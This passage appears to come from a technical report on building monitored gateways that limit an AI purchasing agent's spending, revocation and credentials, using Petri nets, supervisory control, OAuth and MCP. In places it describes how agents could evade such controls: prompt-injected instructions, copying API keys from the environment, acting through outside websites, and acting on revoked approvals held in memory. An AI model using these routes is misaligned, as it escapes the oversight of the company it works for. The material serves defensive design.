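When a revocation and a call arrive together, the gateway has to process one first. The manager should learn which, because the next step depends on whether the authority was revoked before use or the order had already gone out.

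### Revoking after $200 has moved to the helper

Now suppose the agent has passed $200 to its helper and still has $300 and the approval. The helper has just sent a $100 payment to a carrier and has $100 left. The manager revokes the agent's authority. The specification has to say what happens to the helper, and there are several reasonable answers:

| Choice | What the helper may do | What happens to the $500 |
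|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent alone | Spend its remaining $100 | $300 is unusable, and the helper controls $200 |
| Cascade | Start nothing new | $100 is on hold for the carrier, and $400 is unusable |
| Cascade and reclaim | Start nothing new | $100 is on hold for the carrier, and $400 goes back to the finance office |
| Let running work finish | Make the payments that its current job needs | Up to $200 goes to carriers, and the rest goes back to the finance office |

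The payment already sent has to settle in every case. "Running work" in the last row means the helper's whole job, which may include payments it hasn't made yet.

The transfer transition turned two budget marks into two helper marks, which carry no trace of their origin. Removing the agent's live mark therefore doesn't affect the helper unless the helper's own rules test that mark. These two rules give cascade and reclaim:

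```
live(agent) ⊗ live(helper) ⊗ unit@helper  ⊸  live(agent) ⊗ live(helper) ⊗ delivery
revoked(agent) ⊗ unit@helper  ⊸  revoked(agent) ⊗ unit@finance
```

Under the first rule, revoking the agent also stops the helper, but revoking the helper doesn't stop the agent. In a longer chain, each payment needs the live mark of everyone above the payer. The second rule returns one unspent unit at a time, so the gateway has to keep applying it until none are left. It can't return the $100 on hold.

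In the file system, revocation always cascades, because each pass lists the certificates it depends on. Cascading can be unfair. In the movie-rental example of Morgenstern and colleagues, Alice's right to download a film she has paid for depends on a membership certificate. Revoking her membership also ends her access to the film, and the policy has no rule for a refund.

The best choice depends on why the manager revoked the authority. If the company no longer wants the lamp, it doesn't need the delivery either, so cascade and reclaim is right. If she only wants to replace a faulty agent after the lamp has shipped, stopping the delivery would make things worse. The revocation command should therefore state which choice applies, and default to cascade and reclaim because it leaves the least authority in use.

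### Uses before the revocation arrives

If every call goes through one gateway with one ledger, a revocation takes effect at the next call. Some calls may still succeed after the revocation if the helper has its own ledger, or if a service accepts a credential without checking with the issuer, as happens with many access tokens.

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) compares revoking credentials to cache coherence in computers. Each processor keeps its own copies of data from shared memory. When one processor changes a value, the hardware has to invalidate the other copies, which are now out of date. Credentials are like these copies, and a revocation is like the change. When a revocation goes out, an agent that has delegated its authority enters an intermediate state and stays there until all its delegates have confirmed. Parakhin, who works at the identity-management company Okta,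 argues that analyses which treat revocation as instantaneous miss the calls made in that interval.

The paper bounds the number of unauthorized operations for four designs, where v is the number of operations the agent performs per unit of time. The last column gives the results of simulating one agent that performs 100 operations per time step.

| Design | Most operations after revocation | Simulated |
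|---|---|---|
| The issuer notifies every holder | v × network delay | 500 |
| The holder checks at intervals | v × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| The credential expires after a fixed time | v × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The credential needs renewal after n operations | n | 50 |

Only the last bound doesn't depend on the agent's speed, because a faster agent just uses up its operations sooner. If the agent has used k of its n operations when the issuer revokes its authority, it has n − k left. It must then ask for a renewal, which the issuer refuses.

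The simulation adds little to this argument because, with a constant speed, it mostly repeats the multiplication. One of its "exact" matches also depends on an inconsistent input. The prediction of 2,400 assumes a network delay of one step, but the scenario specifies five, which would give a bound of 2,800. In a test with slower agents in a three-level chain of delegation, the count limit did no better than expiry, allowing an average of 32 unauthorized operations compared with 30. The largest reported gain, a factor of 184, comes from a test in which the credential's lifetime was ten times as long as the simulation, so the credential could never expire during the test.

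The bound also applies to each credential separately. Two helpers with 50 operations each can perform 100 between them after a revocation, unless their allowances are shares of a single total. The bound limits the number of operations but not the harm they do, and Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose the most damaging ones.

Consumable grants already have such a bound. A helper that never receives the revocation can spend at most the $200 it holds, and an agent with one approval can place at most one order. The catalogue credential has no such limit, but the company could issue it for 50 searches at a time and renew it after each batch. Parakhin puts the overhead of renewing every 50 operations at 2%, and every ten at 10%. Each batch should also have an expiry date, because otherwise an agent that stops after ten searches could use the other 40 a year later.

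Revoking a permission doesn't erase what an agent has read or stored. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five long-term memory systems for agents, and none reliably withheld facts marked as revoked. Agents acted on revoked policies even when their prompt explicitly prohibited it. The purchasing agent's memory might still contain "the manager has approved the lamp" a week after she changed her mind. That note could lead to an order if the gateway accepts the agent's account of what the manager said, but it does no harm if the gateway reads approvals only from its ledger.

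## Checking the specification and deriving a monitor from it

A company that has written down how its agent gains, spends and loses authority can check those rules before anyone builds the gateway. Four properties matter for the purchasing agent. It must never spend more than $500 or place a second order. No step may create authority that nobody issued. Every task the rules allow must also be able to finish, because a gateway that refused every call would satisfy the other three properties.

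### Turning the properties into questions about the net

*A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems* (Pilipczuk, Schmitz and Sinclair-Banks, 2025) defines the two basic questions that programs for analysing Petri nets answer. The reachability question is whether a net can get from its starting marking to exactly the target marking. The coverability question is whether it can get to a marking with at least as many marks in every place as the target has. Most prohibitions are coverability questions, because a rule that forbids two orders also forbids three.

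| Property | Question about the net | Kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overspending | Can "spent" hold six or more marks? | Coverability | No |
| No second order | Can "orders" hold two or more marks? | Coverability | No |
| No authority from nowhere | Can "budget", "helper" and "spent" together hold six or more marks? | Coverability | No |
| Every allowed task can finish | From every marking the agent can reach, can it still get an order? | One coverability question per reachable marking | Yes |

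Checking whether authority can appear from nowhere involves several places at once. Six units can be spread over "budget", "helper" and "spent" in 28 ways, and each is a separate coverability question, but a reviewer can answer all of them with one place invariant. If the finance office can top up the budget, the net needs a place that counts the top-ups, and the invariant subtracts that count. The reviewer then has to confirm that only the finance office can trigger a top-up.

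Safety doesn't guarantee that a task can finish. With the third transfer permit considered earlier, the agent still can't overspend or order twice, but making three transfers prevents it from placing the order. This version of the net has 28 reachable markings, and in four of them an order has become impossible.

The writer also has to define when a task counts as finished. If a task may end because the manager revokes the agent's authority, markings with a revocation should count as finished. If a task is finished only when exactly $0 remains on hold, checking whether it can finish is a reachability problem.

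### Searching backwards from a second order

A standard coverability algorithm starts at the forbidden marking and works backwards, asking at each step what the net must have held just before. For the second order, the search goes as follows:

1. The target is two marks in "orders".
2. Only the order transition adds a mark there. Before it fired, the net must have held at least one order, one approval and three budget marks.
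3. The earlier order came from the same transition. Before that, the net must have held at least two approvals and six budget marks.
4. No transition adds approvals or budget marks, so going further back only produces larger requirements, and the search stops.

The agent starts with one approval and five budget marks, which meets none of these requirements, so it can never place a second order. The search also shows that a second approval and another $100 would allow one. The search always ends, even if some places can collect unlimited marks, but it may take a very long time.

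### What each method costs

| Method | What it can settle | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Place invariants | Limits that follow from a constant sum | Low: solving linear equations |
| Explicit-state search | Any of the four properties, if the net has finitely many markings | Grows with the number of markings |
| Coverability algorithm | "Never this many" for any ordinary net | EXPSPACE-complete |
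| Reachability algorithm | Exact amounts for any ordinary net | Ackermann-complete |

Invariants are incomplete, meaning a property can hold even though no invariant proves it, as with the earlier rule that no order follows a revocation. Failing to find an invariant therefore doesn't mean there is a fault.

EXPSPACE-complete means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the net, and that no algorithm avoids this in every case. Richard Lipton proved the lower bound in 1976 and Charles Rackoff the upper bound in 1978. The two bounds on memory did not match exactly until *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) closed the gap. It also gives an algorithm that runs in time n^(2^O(d)), where n is the size of the problem and d is the number of places. Roughly, each additional place can square the running time. A much faster algorithm would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis,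 a widely used conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

Reachability is far harder. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that an algorithm exists, and some researchers conjectured that the problem was EXPSPACE-complete too, until *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Elementary* (2018) refuted this. Czerwiński and Orlikowski settled the question in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021), as did Jérôme Leroux independently. They describe the growth with a series of functions in which F₁ doubles a number, F₂(n) is 2ⁿ, and F₃(n) is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. F₃(5) already has almost 20,000 digits. For any k from 3 upwards, reachability with 6k counters is at least as hard as problems whose running time grows like Fₖ, so 18 counters are enough for the tower growth of F₃.

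Checking whether every task can finish is just as hard in general, according to *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity* (2022). It is easier for workflow nets, for which Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt prove it EXPSPACE-complete in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (2022). A workflow net starts with a mark in one place and should end with a mark in another and no marks elsewhere, so the purchasing agent's net would need extra transitions to return unused money and look-ups.

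### What the bounds mean for a few dozen places

The worst cases can occur in a net with 30 places, but the nets in these proofs simulate computers by letting some places collect enormous numbers of marks. Most permission nets start with a fixed amount of authority that runs out. If invariants with positive weights cover every place, each place can hold only a limited number of marks, so a program can list every marking and check all four properties directly.

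The list is often short. The net for Gu and Zhu's release agent, introduced earlier, has 20 places. If each place could independently hold zero or one mark, there would be over a million markings, but it can reach only 32.

The number of marks can affect the number of states to check more than the number of places does. There are 21 ways to divide five $100 units between the agent, the helper and completed payments, but about 1.25 billion ways to divide the same $500 in cents. A checker can use $100 units if every amount is a multiple of $100. Otherwise, it can prove the spending limit with an invariant and search only the order of events. *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems* (Pilipczuk, Schmitz and Sinclair-Banks, 2025) cites a fixed net for which coverability is hard even when only the starting and target amounts change, so reusing the same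 net doesn't remove the difficulty.

If a place has no maximum, for example because the finance office can top up the budget any number of times, the checker needs a coverability tool. *Compiling Petri Net Mutual Reachability in Presburger* (2022) notes that efficient tools exist for coverability, but reachability is difficult in both theory and practice. It therefore helps to write prohibitions as thresholds, such as "never two or more orders", and to avoid conditions on exact amounts.

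### How hard linear logic is to check

The computational complexity of searching for a linear logic proof depends on the connectives and on whether rules are reusable. Lincoln, Mitchell and colleagues (1994) established most of the basic results in *Decision Problems for Propositional Linear Logic*. Lazić and Schmitz (2014) added the result for affine logic in *Non-Elementary Complexities for Branching VASS, MELL, and Extensions*.

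| What the specification may contain | Deciding whether a proof exists |
|---|---|
| ⊗ and ⊸, with every rule counted | In NP |
| The same, plus & and ⊕ | PSPACE-complete |
| ⊗ and ⊸, with reusable exchange rules in Γ | As hard as Petri net reachability |
| ⊗ and ⊸, with ! anywhere | At least as hard as reachability; whether it is decidable was open in 2014 |
| All connectives, affine | Tower-complete |
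| All connectives, strictly linear | Undecidable |

"In NP" means every provable goal has a proof short enough to check quickly. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved in polynomial memory, but known methods can still take exponential time. The time needed to solve Tower-complete problems grows like F₃.

The purchasing agent's order rule is a reusable exchange rule, so checking a strict goal, which lists every leftover, is a reachability question. Checking a goal such as order ⊗ ⊤, which accepts any leftovers, is a coverability question. The agent's amounts are small and fixed, so a program can answer both questions by listing the markings.

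Undecidability comes from combining reusable rules with outcomes that somebody else chooses. If an order rule ends in "accepted ⊕ refused", a proof must succeed for both answers. Lincoln and colleagues use this kind of branching to imitate a counter machine's test for zero, which ordinary Petri nets lack. Suzuki and Sano (2025) prove in *Undecidability of Linear Logics without Weakening* that the logic remains undecidable even without the right to discard reusable formulas. A specification writer who needs such outcomes can cap every resource and check the resulting finite net.

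### Can the agents make sure of the result?

Reachability analysis checks whether some run leads to an order, but that run may depend on the supplier's cooperation. Strategy logics can express that a group of agents is able to bring about a result whatever everyone else does, and resource-bounded alternating-time temporal logic (RB-ATL) adds a budget for the group. For example, an RB-ATL formula can state that the purchasing agent and its helper, with $500, one approval and three look-ups, can ensure that the lamp arrives. If the only supplier may refuse the order, the formula is false, even though a successful run exists.

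Refunds make these questions harder. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (2015) proves that checking such formulas is EXPSPACE-hard if actions can both consume and produce resources. Checking needs only polynomial memory if there is one resource, and it is also tractable if actions only consume resources. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) gives simpler algorithms for models in which one resource, such as time, always decreases.

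The algorithm discussed in *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (2013) takes time exponential in the number of agents, the number of resources and the number of digits in the largest starting amount. A company may therefore want to use these logics for a small model of the main decisions and track exact amounts in the ledger.

### Computing what the gateway should refuse

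So far, a person has written the rules and a program has checked them. In supervisory control, a theory from the 1980s, a person lists the forbidden and finished markings, and a program works out which actions to refuse. Gu and Zhu apply this to AI agents.

Their gateway admits a tool call only if it passes four checks:

1. The interface can match the call to a transition in the net.
2. A validator accepts the call's arguments.
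3. The current marking enables the transition.
4. The supervisor, a table computed in advance, permits it.

A tool call is a controllable transition because the gateway can refuse it, but the gateway can't prevent a test result, a manager's decision or a network failure, so these are uncontrollable. A supervisor has to keep the system safe whatever uncontrollable events follow.

Some rules need only one extra place, called a monitor place. The place for unspent approvals, described earlier, is an example. It enforces the rule that deployments of new software never exceed approvals:

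```
deployments − approvals ≤ 0
```

The place starts with no marks. Each approval adds one and each deployment takes one, and the number of marks can't fall below zero.

The same construction works for other limits on how often transitions fire. The number on the right becomes the starting number of marks, and the numbers on the left become arc weights. For the purchasing agent, the budget rule is:

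```
3 × orders + transfers ≤ 5
```

This gives the agent's net a "budget" place with five marks. An order takes three of them and a transfer takes one.

A monitor place blocks only calls that would break its rule, provided that the gateway can refuse every transition that takes marks from the place. It doesn't ensure that tasks can finish, because the budget may run out first. If an uncontrollable event can break the rule, the gateway has to refuse an earlier transition, and a program has to work out which one.

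### The maximally permissive supervisor

The program starts with all reachable markings and removes the forbidden ones. Then it repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Remove every marking from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed marking.
2. Remove every marking from which no run through the remaining markings leads to a finished one.

The supervisor permits a call only if it leads to a remaining marking. If the starting marking is not among those that remain, no supervisor can both keep the system safe and ensure that tasks can always finish. Otherwise, this supervisor is maximally permissive, as Gu and Zhu show, meaning that at any marking reached by another supervisor that meets both requirements, it permits every call that the other permits.

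Suppose the agent orders a lamp for $300, and the shop may then add a $100 delivery charge to its final invoice. The company forbids any charge that exceeds the agent's remaining budget, and a task is finished once the agent has paid the invoice.

- If the agent has ordered and passed on $200, it has nothing left for the charge. The gateway can't refuse the invoice, so step 1 removes this marking.
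- If the agent has passed on $200 but hasn't ordered yet, its only way to finish was to order, which leads to the removed marking. Step 2 therefore removes this marking too.

The supervisor now lets the agent transfer the first $100 but refuses the second $100 until the final invoice arrives. If the invoice has no delivery charge, the agent can then transfer the rest. This rule follows from the forbidden marking and the fact that the gateway can't refuse the invoice, so nobody had to write it.

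The computation takes time at most proportional to the number of transitions times the square of the number of markings. Once the table exists, the gateway only has to look up each call.

### Why the release agent needs a second step

Gu and Zhu's release agent plans a software change, runs tests and a security scan, obtains an approval and starts a rollout. An incident may freeze all releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze. They computed the supervisor for five versions of the process:

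| Version of the rollout | Reachable markings | Reachable under the supervisor | Can it deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, and the gateway can stop it from completing | 27 | 20 | No |
| The agent can also abort a rollout during a freeze | 28 | 20 | No |
| Freezes can also end | 30 | 28 | Yes |
| The same, but a started rollout completes by itself | 30 | 20 | No |
| Two steps, with a separate command to publish | 32 | 30 | Yes |

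In the first two versions, a freeze never ends, so an approval that arrives before a freeze could leave the task stuck. The supervisor avoids this by blocking approvals.

The fourth version is more realistic than the third because deployment systems usually complete a rollout without asking the agent again. An incident can then occur between the start and the completion, and the gateway can't refuse either the incident or the completion. Every marking with a rollout under way is therefore unsafe, so a safe supervisor must never let a rollout start. The supervisor also blocks the approval, which is a human decision that software can't really refuse. When Gu and Zhu treat test results and reviews as uncontrollable too, no supervisor can both keep the system safe and ensure that tasks can always finish.

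The fifth version solves the problem by separating rollout from publication. If an incident occurs after the rollout starts, the gateway refuses the publish command until the freeze ends. A safe release process therefore needs a step that the gateway can still refuse after the rollout starts. Similarly, if a manager must be able to stop a purchase after the agent has submitted it, the shop has to wait for the gateway's final confirmation.

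### What a refused agent does next

In the original theory, a refused action simply doesn't happen. But a language model receives an error message and may try again, and each attempt uses another model call. Refusing as little as possible at each step can therefore lead to more refusals overall.

Gu and Zhu give an example in which an agent can reach its goal directly or through an intermediate state. That state is safe, but the agent may propose a harmful action there. Let a be the probability that it proposes entering the intermediate state, and b the probability that it proposes the harmful action once inside. The expected number of model calls is:

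```
maximally permissive supervisor:     1 + a / (1 − b)
stricter supervisor, which
refuses to let the agent enter:      1 / (1 − a)
```

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.99, perhaps because a planted instruction keeps prompting the agent to take the harmful action, a run takes 51 calls on average under the permissive supervisor and two under the stricter one. Both supervisors are safe, but with a limit of ten calls, the agent would fail to finish in about 46% of runs under the permissive one and 0.1% under the stricter one.

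Gu and Zhu therefore refine the maximally permissive supervisor to also refuse a safe call when admitting it has a higher expected cost than refusing it and waiting for another proposal. This requires an estimate of what the agent will propose. A bad estimate can't make the system unsafe, because the refinement only adds refusals, but it can waste calls. If the agent actually proposes a with probability 0.99 and b with probability 0.01, the stricter supervisor needs 100 calls on average and the permissive one needs two.

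For the release agent, the refinement decides whether the security scan should run before the tests. Gu and Zhu assume that 15% of proposals are invalid and that the agent otherwise chooses equally between the available steps. The exception is when the tests have run but the scan hasn't. The agent then asks to deploy immediately with probability h and otherwise asks for the scan. Running the scan first saves calls if:

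```
1/(1 − h) − 1/0.85  >  1/0.425
```

The left side is the saving between the two checks. The agent needs 1/(1 − h) proposals on average to get from the tests to the scan, but only 1/0.85 to get from the scan to the tests. The right side is the average number of extra proposals at the start when the gateway refuses the tests and waits for the agent to ask for the scan. The condition simplifies to 1/(1 − h) > 60/17, so h must be greater than 43/60, about 72%. Above this threshold, one monitor place makes the scan run first.

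This reduces the average number of extra refusals caused by premature requests from 4.4 to 1.2 at h = 0.9, and from 24.4 to 1.2 at h = 0.98. Changing the order doesn't help if the agent is equally likely to make premature requests after either check.

The threshold comes from assumed probabilities, not measurements of a real agent. The model also assumes that a refused agent draws its next proposal from the same probabilities and has no information about which calls the supervisor would accept. A real agent may learn from the error, repeat the same call or give up. These assumptions affect the predicted savings but not the safety result.

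### When safety carries over to running software

A proof about a net applies to the actual gateway only if the two match. Gu and Zhu list four assumptions and give examples to show that none can be left out. For the purchasing agent, they would mean the following:

| Assumption | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The starting marking matches the real starting state | The ledger starts with an approval that the manager never gave |
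| Each real step matches the step recorded in the net | The interface records a $3,000 order as a $300 order |
| Every harmful state corresponds to a forbidden marking | An order goes to a thief's address, which the net doesn't represent |
| No action or outside event bypasses the gateway | The agent orders through the shop's website, or a revocation never reaches the ledger |

The second assumption also requires that the gateway process calls and outside events one at a time and that an admitted action take effect together with its record. Gu and Zhu think errors are most likely at the interface between calls and transitions.

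Keeping credentials away from the agent prevents it from bypassing the gateway, but doesn't ensure that outside events get reported. The gateway can't react to an unreported event, so it may have to query the source directly, for example by checking for a revocation before each order. If the gateway receives an event that the net doesn't allow at that moment, it stops admitting calls and asks a human.

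### What a model check, a proof and a test establish

A bounded model check examines every run up to a chosen length, or every state of a system of a chosen small size. The TLA+ check of the settlement protocol covered two units and two actors, and Agenra's search covered sequences of up to eight events. The first could miss a fault that needs a third actor, and the second could miss one that needs a ninth event. If a net has finitely many markings and the search visits all of them, the check is exhaustive for that net and starting marking.

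A proof assistant such as Lean can check a theorem that covers any amount and any number of steps. But the theorem applies only to the definitions it uses, so if the definition of a payment leaves out delivery charges, the proof doesn't cover them.

A test runs the actual code, so it can reveal where the code differs from the model, but only in the cases it tries. Gu and Zhu simulated their release agent with a script instead of a language model and ran 10,000 episodes at each setting. A planted instruction made the script request an immediate deployment in up to half of its proposals. With the gateway in place, every unauthorized deployment was blocked and every task was completed, though the gateway also refused about 1.5 legitimate but premature proposals per episode. A simulated classifier that looked only for injected requests let unauthorized deployments through in about 15% of episodes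 even without an attack, because the script sometimes tried to deploy too early.

Every unauthorized deployment the script requested lacked an approval, so the net alone blocked it, and the test never exercised the supervisor's refusals. The proof covers those refusals for every sequence of proposals, but only under the four assumptions, which the simulation didn't test on a real deployment system.

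### A checking procedure

1. **List the forbidden, finished and successful markings.** Keep success separate, because a task can finish when the agent gives up.
2. **Mark each transition as controllable or uncontrollable.** Supplier replies, late charges, human decisions and revocations are uncontrollable.
3. **Find invariants for every consumable grant.** They prove limits for any number of calls and show which places have a maximum.
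4. **Search all markings if the net is bounded.** If some place has no maximum, use a coverability tool for the prohibitions, and set a limit on that place before asking about exact amounts.
5. **Compute the supervisor.** If it refuses a step that the company needs, change the process, for example by adding a confirmation that the gateway can refuse.
6. **Check that the agent can still succeed.** Under the supervisor, at least one run should produce an order, and every transition that the company intends to use should fire in some run.
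7. **Break each rule deliberately.** Remove the approval from the order rule, for example, and confirm that the check now finds a violation.
8. **Compare the real gateway with the net.** Send the same calls to both, including simultaneous calls and lost replies, and check the four assumptions.

### Signs of a vacuous proof

A proof is vacuous if it succeeds for a reason unrelated to the protection it is supposed to establish. The simplest example is a proof that a gateway is safe when the gateway refuses everything. Requiring tasks to finish doesn't always expose the problem. In the fourth version of the release process, the supervisor is safe but never deploys anything. Every task can still finish, but only because an abandoned release counts as finished.

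A transition that can never fire is another sign. Blondin and colleagues call a net quasi-live if each of its transitions can fire in at least one run, and checking this takes one coverability question per transition. If the order transition fails the check, "no second order" is true simply because no order can be placed, so the company learns nothing from it about its approval rule. The same happens if somebody forgets to put an approval in the starting marking.

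A property can also hold because the model leaves out the event that would break it. For example, a net that doesn't model late charges will pass any check on them.

A fault in one rule is hardest to notice when another rule hides it. Suppose a programmer forgets to make the order transition take the approval. The check that the agent can't place a second order still passes, because the first order leaves only $200 and a lamp costs $300. Starting the check with $600, enough for two orders, reveals the fault. The company therefore has to test the approval rule with more money than the agent will have in practice, and the budget with spare approvals.

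## Comparing the model with API keys and access tokens

A specification that passes every check still has to run on the credentials that suppliers issue. The models in the earlier sections assume that each grant has one holder and a quantity that falls with each use, that nobody can use a grant after it is withdrawn, and that the writer listed every grant before the task began. Common credentials meet few of these assumptions, so the gateway and its ledger have to enforce the rest.

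Many suppliers accept either an API key or an access token issued under OAuth, a family of standards for giving an application limited access to a service. An authorization server issues the token to a client, which presents it to the service with every request. For the purchasing agent, the gateway is the client, and the supplier runs both the authorization server and the shop.

### One credential, many holders

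An API key and the usual kind of access token are both strings of characters. This kind of token is called a bearer token because the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. In linear logic, the rule unit@agent ⊸ unit@helper moves a unit from the agent to the helper, so the agent no longer has it. But when the agent sends the helper a bearer token, the agent keeps a working copy.

The service may not notice the extra holder. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that an attacker who finds a token in a client's storage or a server's log can send requests that look legitimate. A company gets closer to exclusive ownership by keeping every token in the gateway. The agent and the helper then own only ledger entries, and each entry has one owner because only the gateway can change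 it.

An OAuth extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) makes a stolen token harder to use. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the authorization server ties the access token to the public key. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a proof containing the request's method and address, the time and a new identifier. A thief who copies only the token can't sign such a proof.

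DPoP doesn't limit how many times a client can use a token. The rightful client can sign a new proof for every request, so a DPoP token for placing orders works as well for the tenth order as for the first. A service can refuse a proof whose identifier it has already recorded, but that only stops replays of that proof. The proof also doesn't cover the request body, which normally contains an order's price. And if the agent itself can use the private key, a planted instruction can make it sign a harmful request.

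### Scopes don't have quantities

OAuth uses scopes, which are names for kinds of access, to specify what a token permits. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives "files:read" and "files:write" as examples. A supplier might define "orders:create", which would permit any number of orders at any price. Listing the scope twice grants no further access, so a scope behaves like a formula in Γ.

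A supplier could also use OAuth's extension for structured authorization details to write an amount, such as $500, into a signed token. Like the dollar figure in an AIP token, this amount is a spending limit. It would still be $500 after the agent had spent $300, because changing the text would invalidate the signature.

The current balance has to come from somewhere else. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard request that a service can send to the authorization server to ask about a token. The reply must include whether the token is active, and it may add the token's scopes, client, expiry time and unique identifier. No standard field gives the number of remaining uses, though a supplier may define its own fields.

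Adding a balance field to the introspection response wouldn't prevent overspending, because introspection reads the token's state without deducting anything. Two servers that check the token at the same moment could both accept an order for the last $300, as in Khan's Python program, which doesn't use a lock.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

An access token often comes with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client sends to the authorization server to get new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request for cancelling either kind of token. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens.

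The difference exists because some services never check access tokens with the authorization server. A self-contained token carries its scopes and expiry time in signed text, so the service can check it alone. If the authorization server marks such a token as revoked, the service receives no notice unless the supplier has built a separate channel for revocations. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that no standard for that channel existed. The other common design is a handle, a string that only points to a record at the authorization server. The service has to look up the record, so it can detect the revocation.

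Suppose the supplier issues a token at 10:00, the manager withdraws the agent's access at 10:05, and someone holding a copy of the token makes one call per second. Ignoring network delays, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | The copy can work until | Calls after 10:05 | Routine requests to the authorization server per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token, valid for 60 minutes | 11:00 | 3,300 | 1 |
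| Self-contained token, valid for 5 minutes and then renewed | 10:10 at the latest | Up to 300 | 12 |
| Introspection, with each answer reused for 60 seconds | 10:06 at the latest | Up to 60 | 60 |
| Introspection for every call | 10:05 | None | 3,600 |

In the second design, the worst case is a renewal just before 10:05. The revocation cancels the refresh token, which prevents further renewals, but the newest access token still works for its full five minutes. In the third, the worst case is that the service reuses an answer it received just before the revocation. Richer permits services to reuse answers but warns that they then act on older information. Checking every call removes this delay, except for calls already running, but makes every call depend on the authorization server.

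A company can combine the designs. If the shop reuses introspection answers for ten minutes but tokens expire after five, the five-minute limit applies, provided that the shop checks the expiry time.

These windows matter only for copies outside the gateway, since the gateway stops at the next call. Revocation at the supplier protects against copies the company doesn't know about.

The revocation request has some traps for whoever writes the procedure:

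- Revoking an access token may leave its refresh token valid, so the client can simply fetch another access token. Revoking the refresh token is safer, because a server that supports both kinds should then cancel the access tokens as well.
- The server reports success even if the string it received isn't a valid token. If the gateway sends the wrong string, it gets the same answer as for a real revocation. The company can test the result by trying a harmless call with the old token.
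- A "service unavailable" error means that the client has to assume the token still exists.
- A client can revoke only its own tokens. If the helper is a separate client, the agent's gateway can't cancel the helper's token with this request.

The last restriction is a problem in an emergency, when the company may want to cancel everything at once. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes a request that a security tool or identity provider could send to have an authorization server revoke all of a user's existing tokens.

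### Credentials that are good for one use

OAuth does consume one credential, the authorization code, when a client first gets access. After a user approves the request, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with the code, which the client exchanges for an access token. OAuth forbids using a code twice. If someone presents it again, the server must refuse the request and should revoke the tokens it issued the first time, because the code may have been stolen.

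The Model Context Protocol also requires PKCE, which ties the authorization code to the client that requested it. The client generates a secret and first sends a value computed from it. It must then send the secret itself to exchange the code, so an attacker who intercepts the code can't redeem it.

Many authorization servers also rotate refresh tokens, meaning that each renewal replaces the old refresh token with a new one. In linear logic, the two exchanges look like this:

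```
code ⊸ !access ⊗ refresh
refresh ⊸ !access ⊗ refresh
```

The first rule uses up a code, but the client can use the resulting access token any number of times until it expires, so one approval from the user can lead to hundreds of orders. The second rule uses up one refresh token and produces another, like the search transition in the Petri net, so the number of renewals has no limit either. Rotation ensures that only one refresh token in the chain is valid at a time.

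Its purpose is to expose theft. If a thief and the rightful client both have a copy, one of them will eventually present a token that the other has already used. The server can't tell which of them is the thief, so it cancels the whole chain. A lost reply looks exactly the same:

| Event | Valid at the server | Held by the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Refresh token 1 | Refresh token 1 |
| The gateway asks for a renewal, and the server issues token 2 | Refresh token 2 | Refresh token 1 |
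| The reply is lost | Refresh token 2 | Refresh token 1 |
| The gateway tries again with token 1 | None | Refresh token 1 |

Somebody now has to sign in and approve access again. If this happens at night, the purchasing agent can't place orders until morning. Two processes that share one refresh token can cause the same failure without any network fault, because the slower process presents a token that the faster one has just used. The gateway should therefore do all renewals itself, one at a time.

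Some servers accept the previous refresh token for a short grace period so that the client can recover from a lost reply, but a thief's copy also works during that period. The stricter rule is to treat any reuse of the previous token as theft. After a lost reply, this rule only interrupts the work, whereas retrying an order that got no reply can result in a second lamp. A company that can tolerate interruptions should therefore prefer the strict rule.

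Neither exchange gives the company a single-use permission to buy something, so the gateway still has to record each order itself.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), clients act for the agent and servers offer tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building them. The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 bases authorization on OAuth.

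The rules deal mainly with where a token works. A client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for other servers. A server that calls another service needs a separate token for that service and may not pass on the one it received. The revision also forbids clients from reusing their credentials with a different authorization server. Access tokens should be short-lived. Authorization servers must rotate the refresh tokens of public clients, which are programs that can't store a secret securely, such as an app on a user's computer.

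These authorization rules make a stolen token less useful, but they don't set a spending limit or a maximum number of calls for the rightful client. Separate tokens also make it harder to track total use across services. Suppose the agent calls a shop's MCP server, which then uses its own token to pay a carrier. The agent's token doesn't limit how much the server may spend at the carrier, so the company needs a ledger that covers both payments.

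Authorization is optional in MCP, and its authorization rules apply only to servers reached over HTTP. A server that runs as a local process and communicates with the client over standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment. If the agent can run commands that read that environment, it can copy an API key stored there and call the service directly.

Scopes can also accumulate during a task. Suppose the purchasing agent's token has only the "catalogue:read" scope, and the agent tries to place an order. The server refuses and names the missing scope, "orders:create". The client is then supposed to request a new token with that scope and every scope it requested before, so that it keeps the access it still needs. This is called step-up authorization. After three such requests, the token may combine the permissions for three different tasks.

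The authorization server can still refuse a request for more scopes, and a client acting for a user normally sends the user back to the approval screen. But each approval adds authority that the client can reuse, and MCP doesn't require the client to give up a scope after the call that needed it. The gateway should check every such request against the specification and reject any that no grant covers. It can also request a narrow token again when the step is complete.

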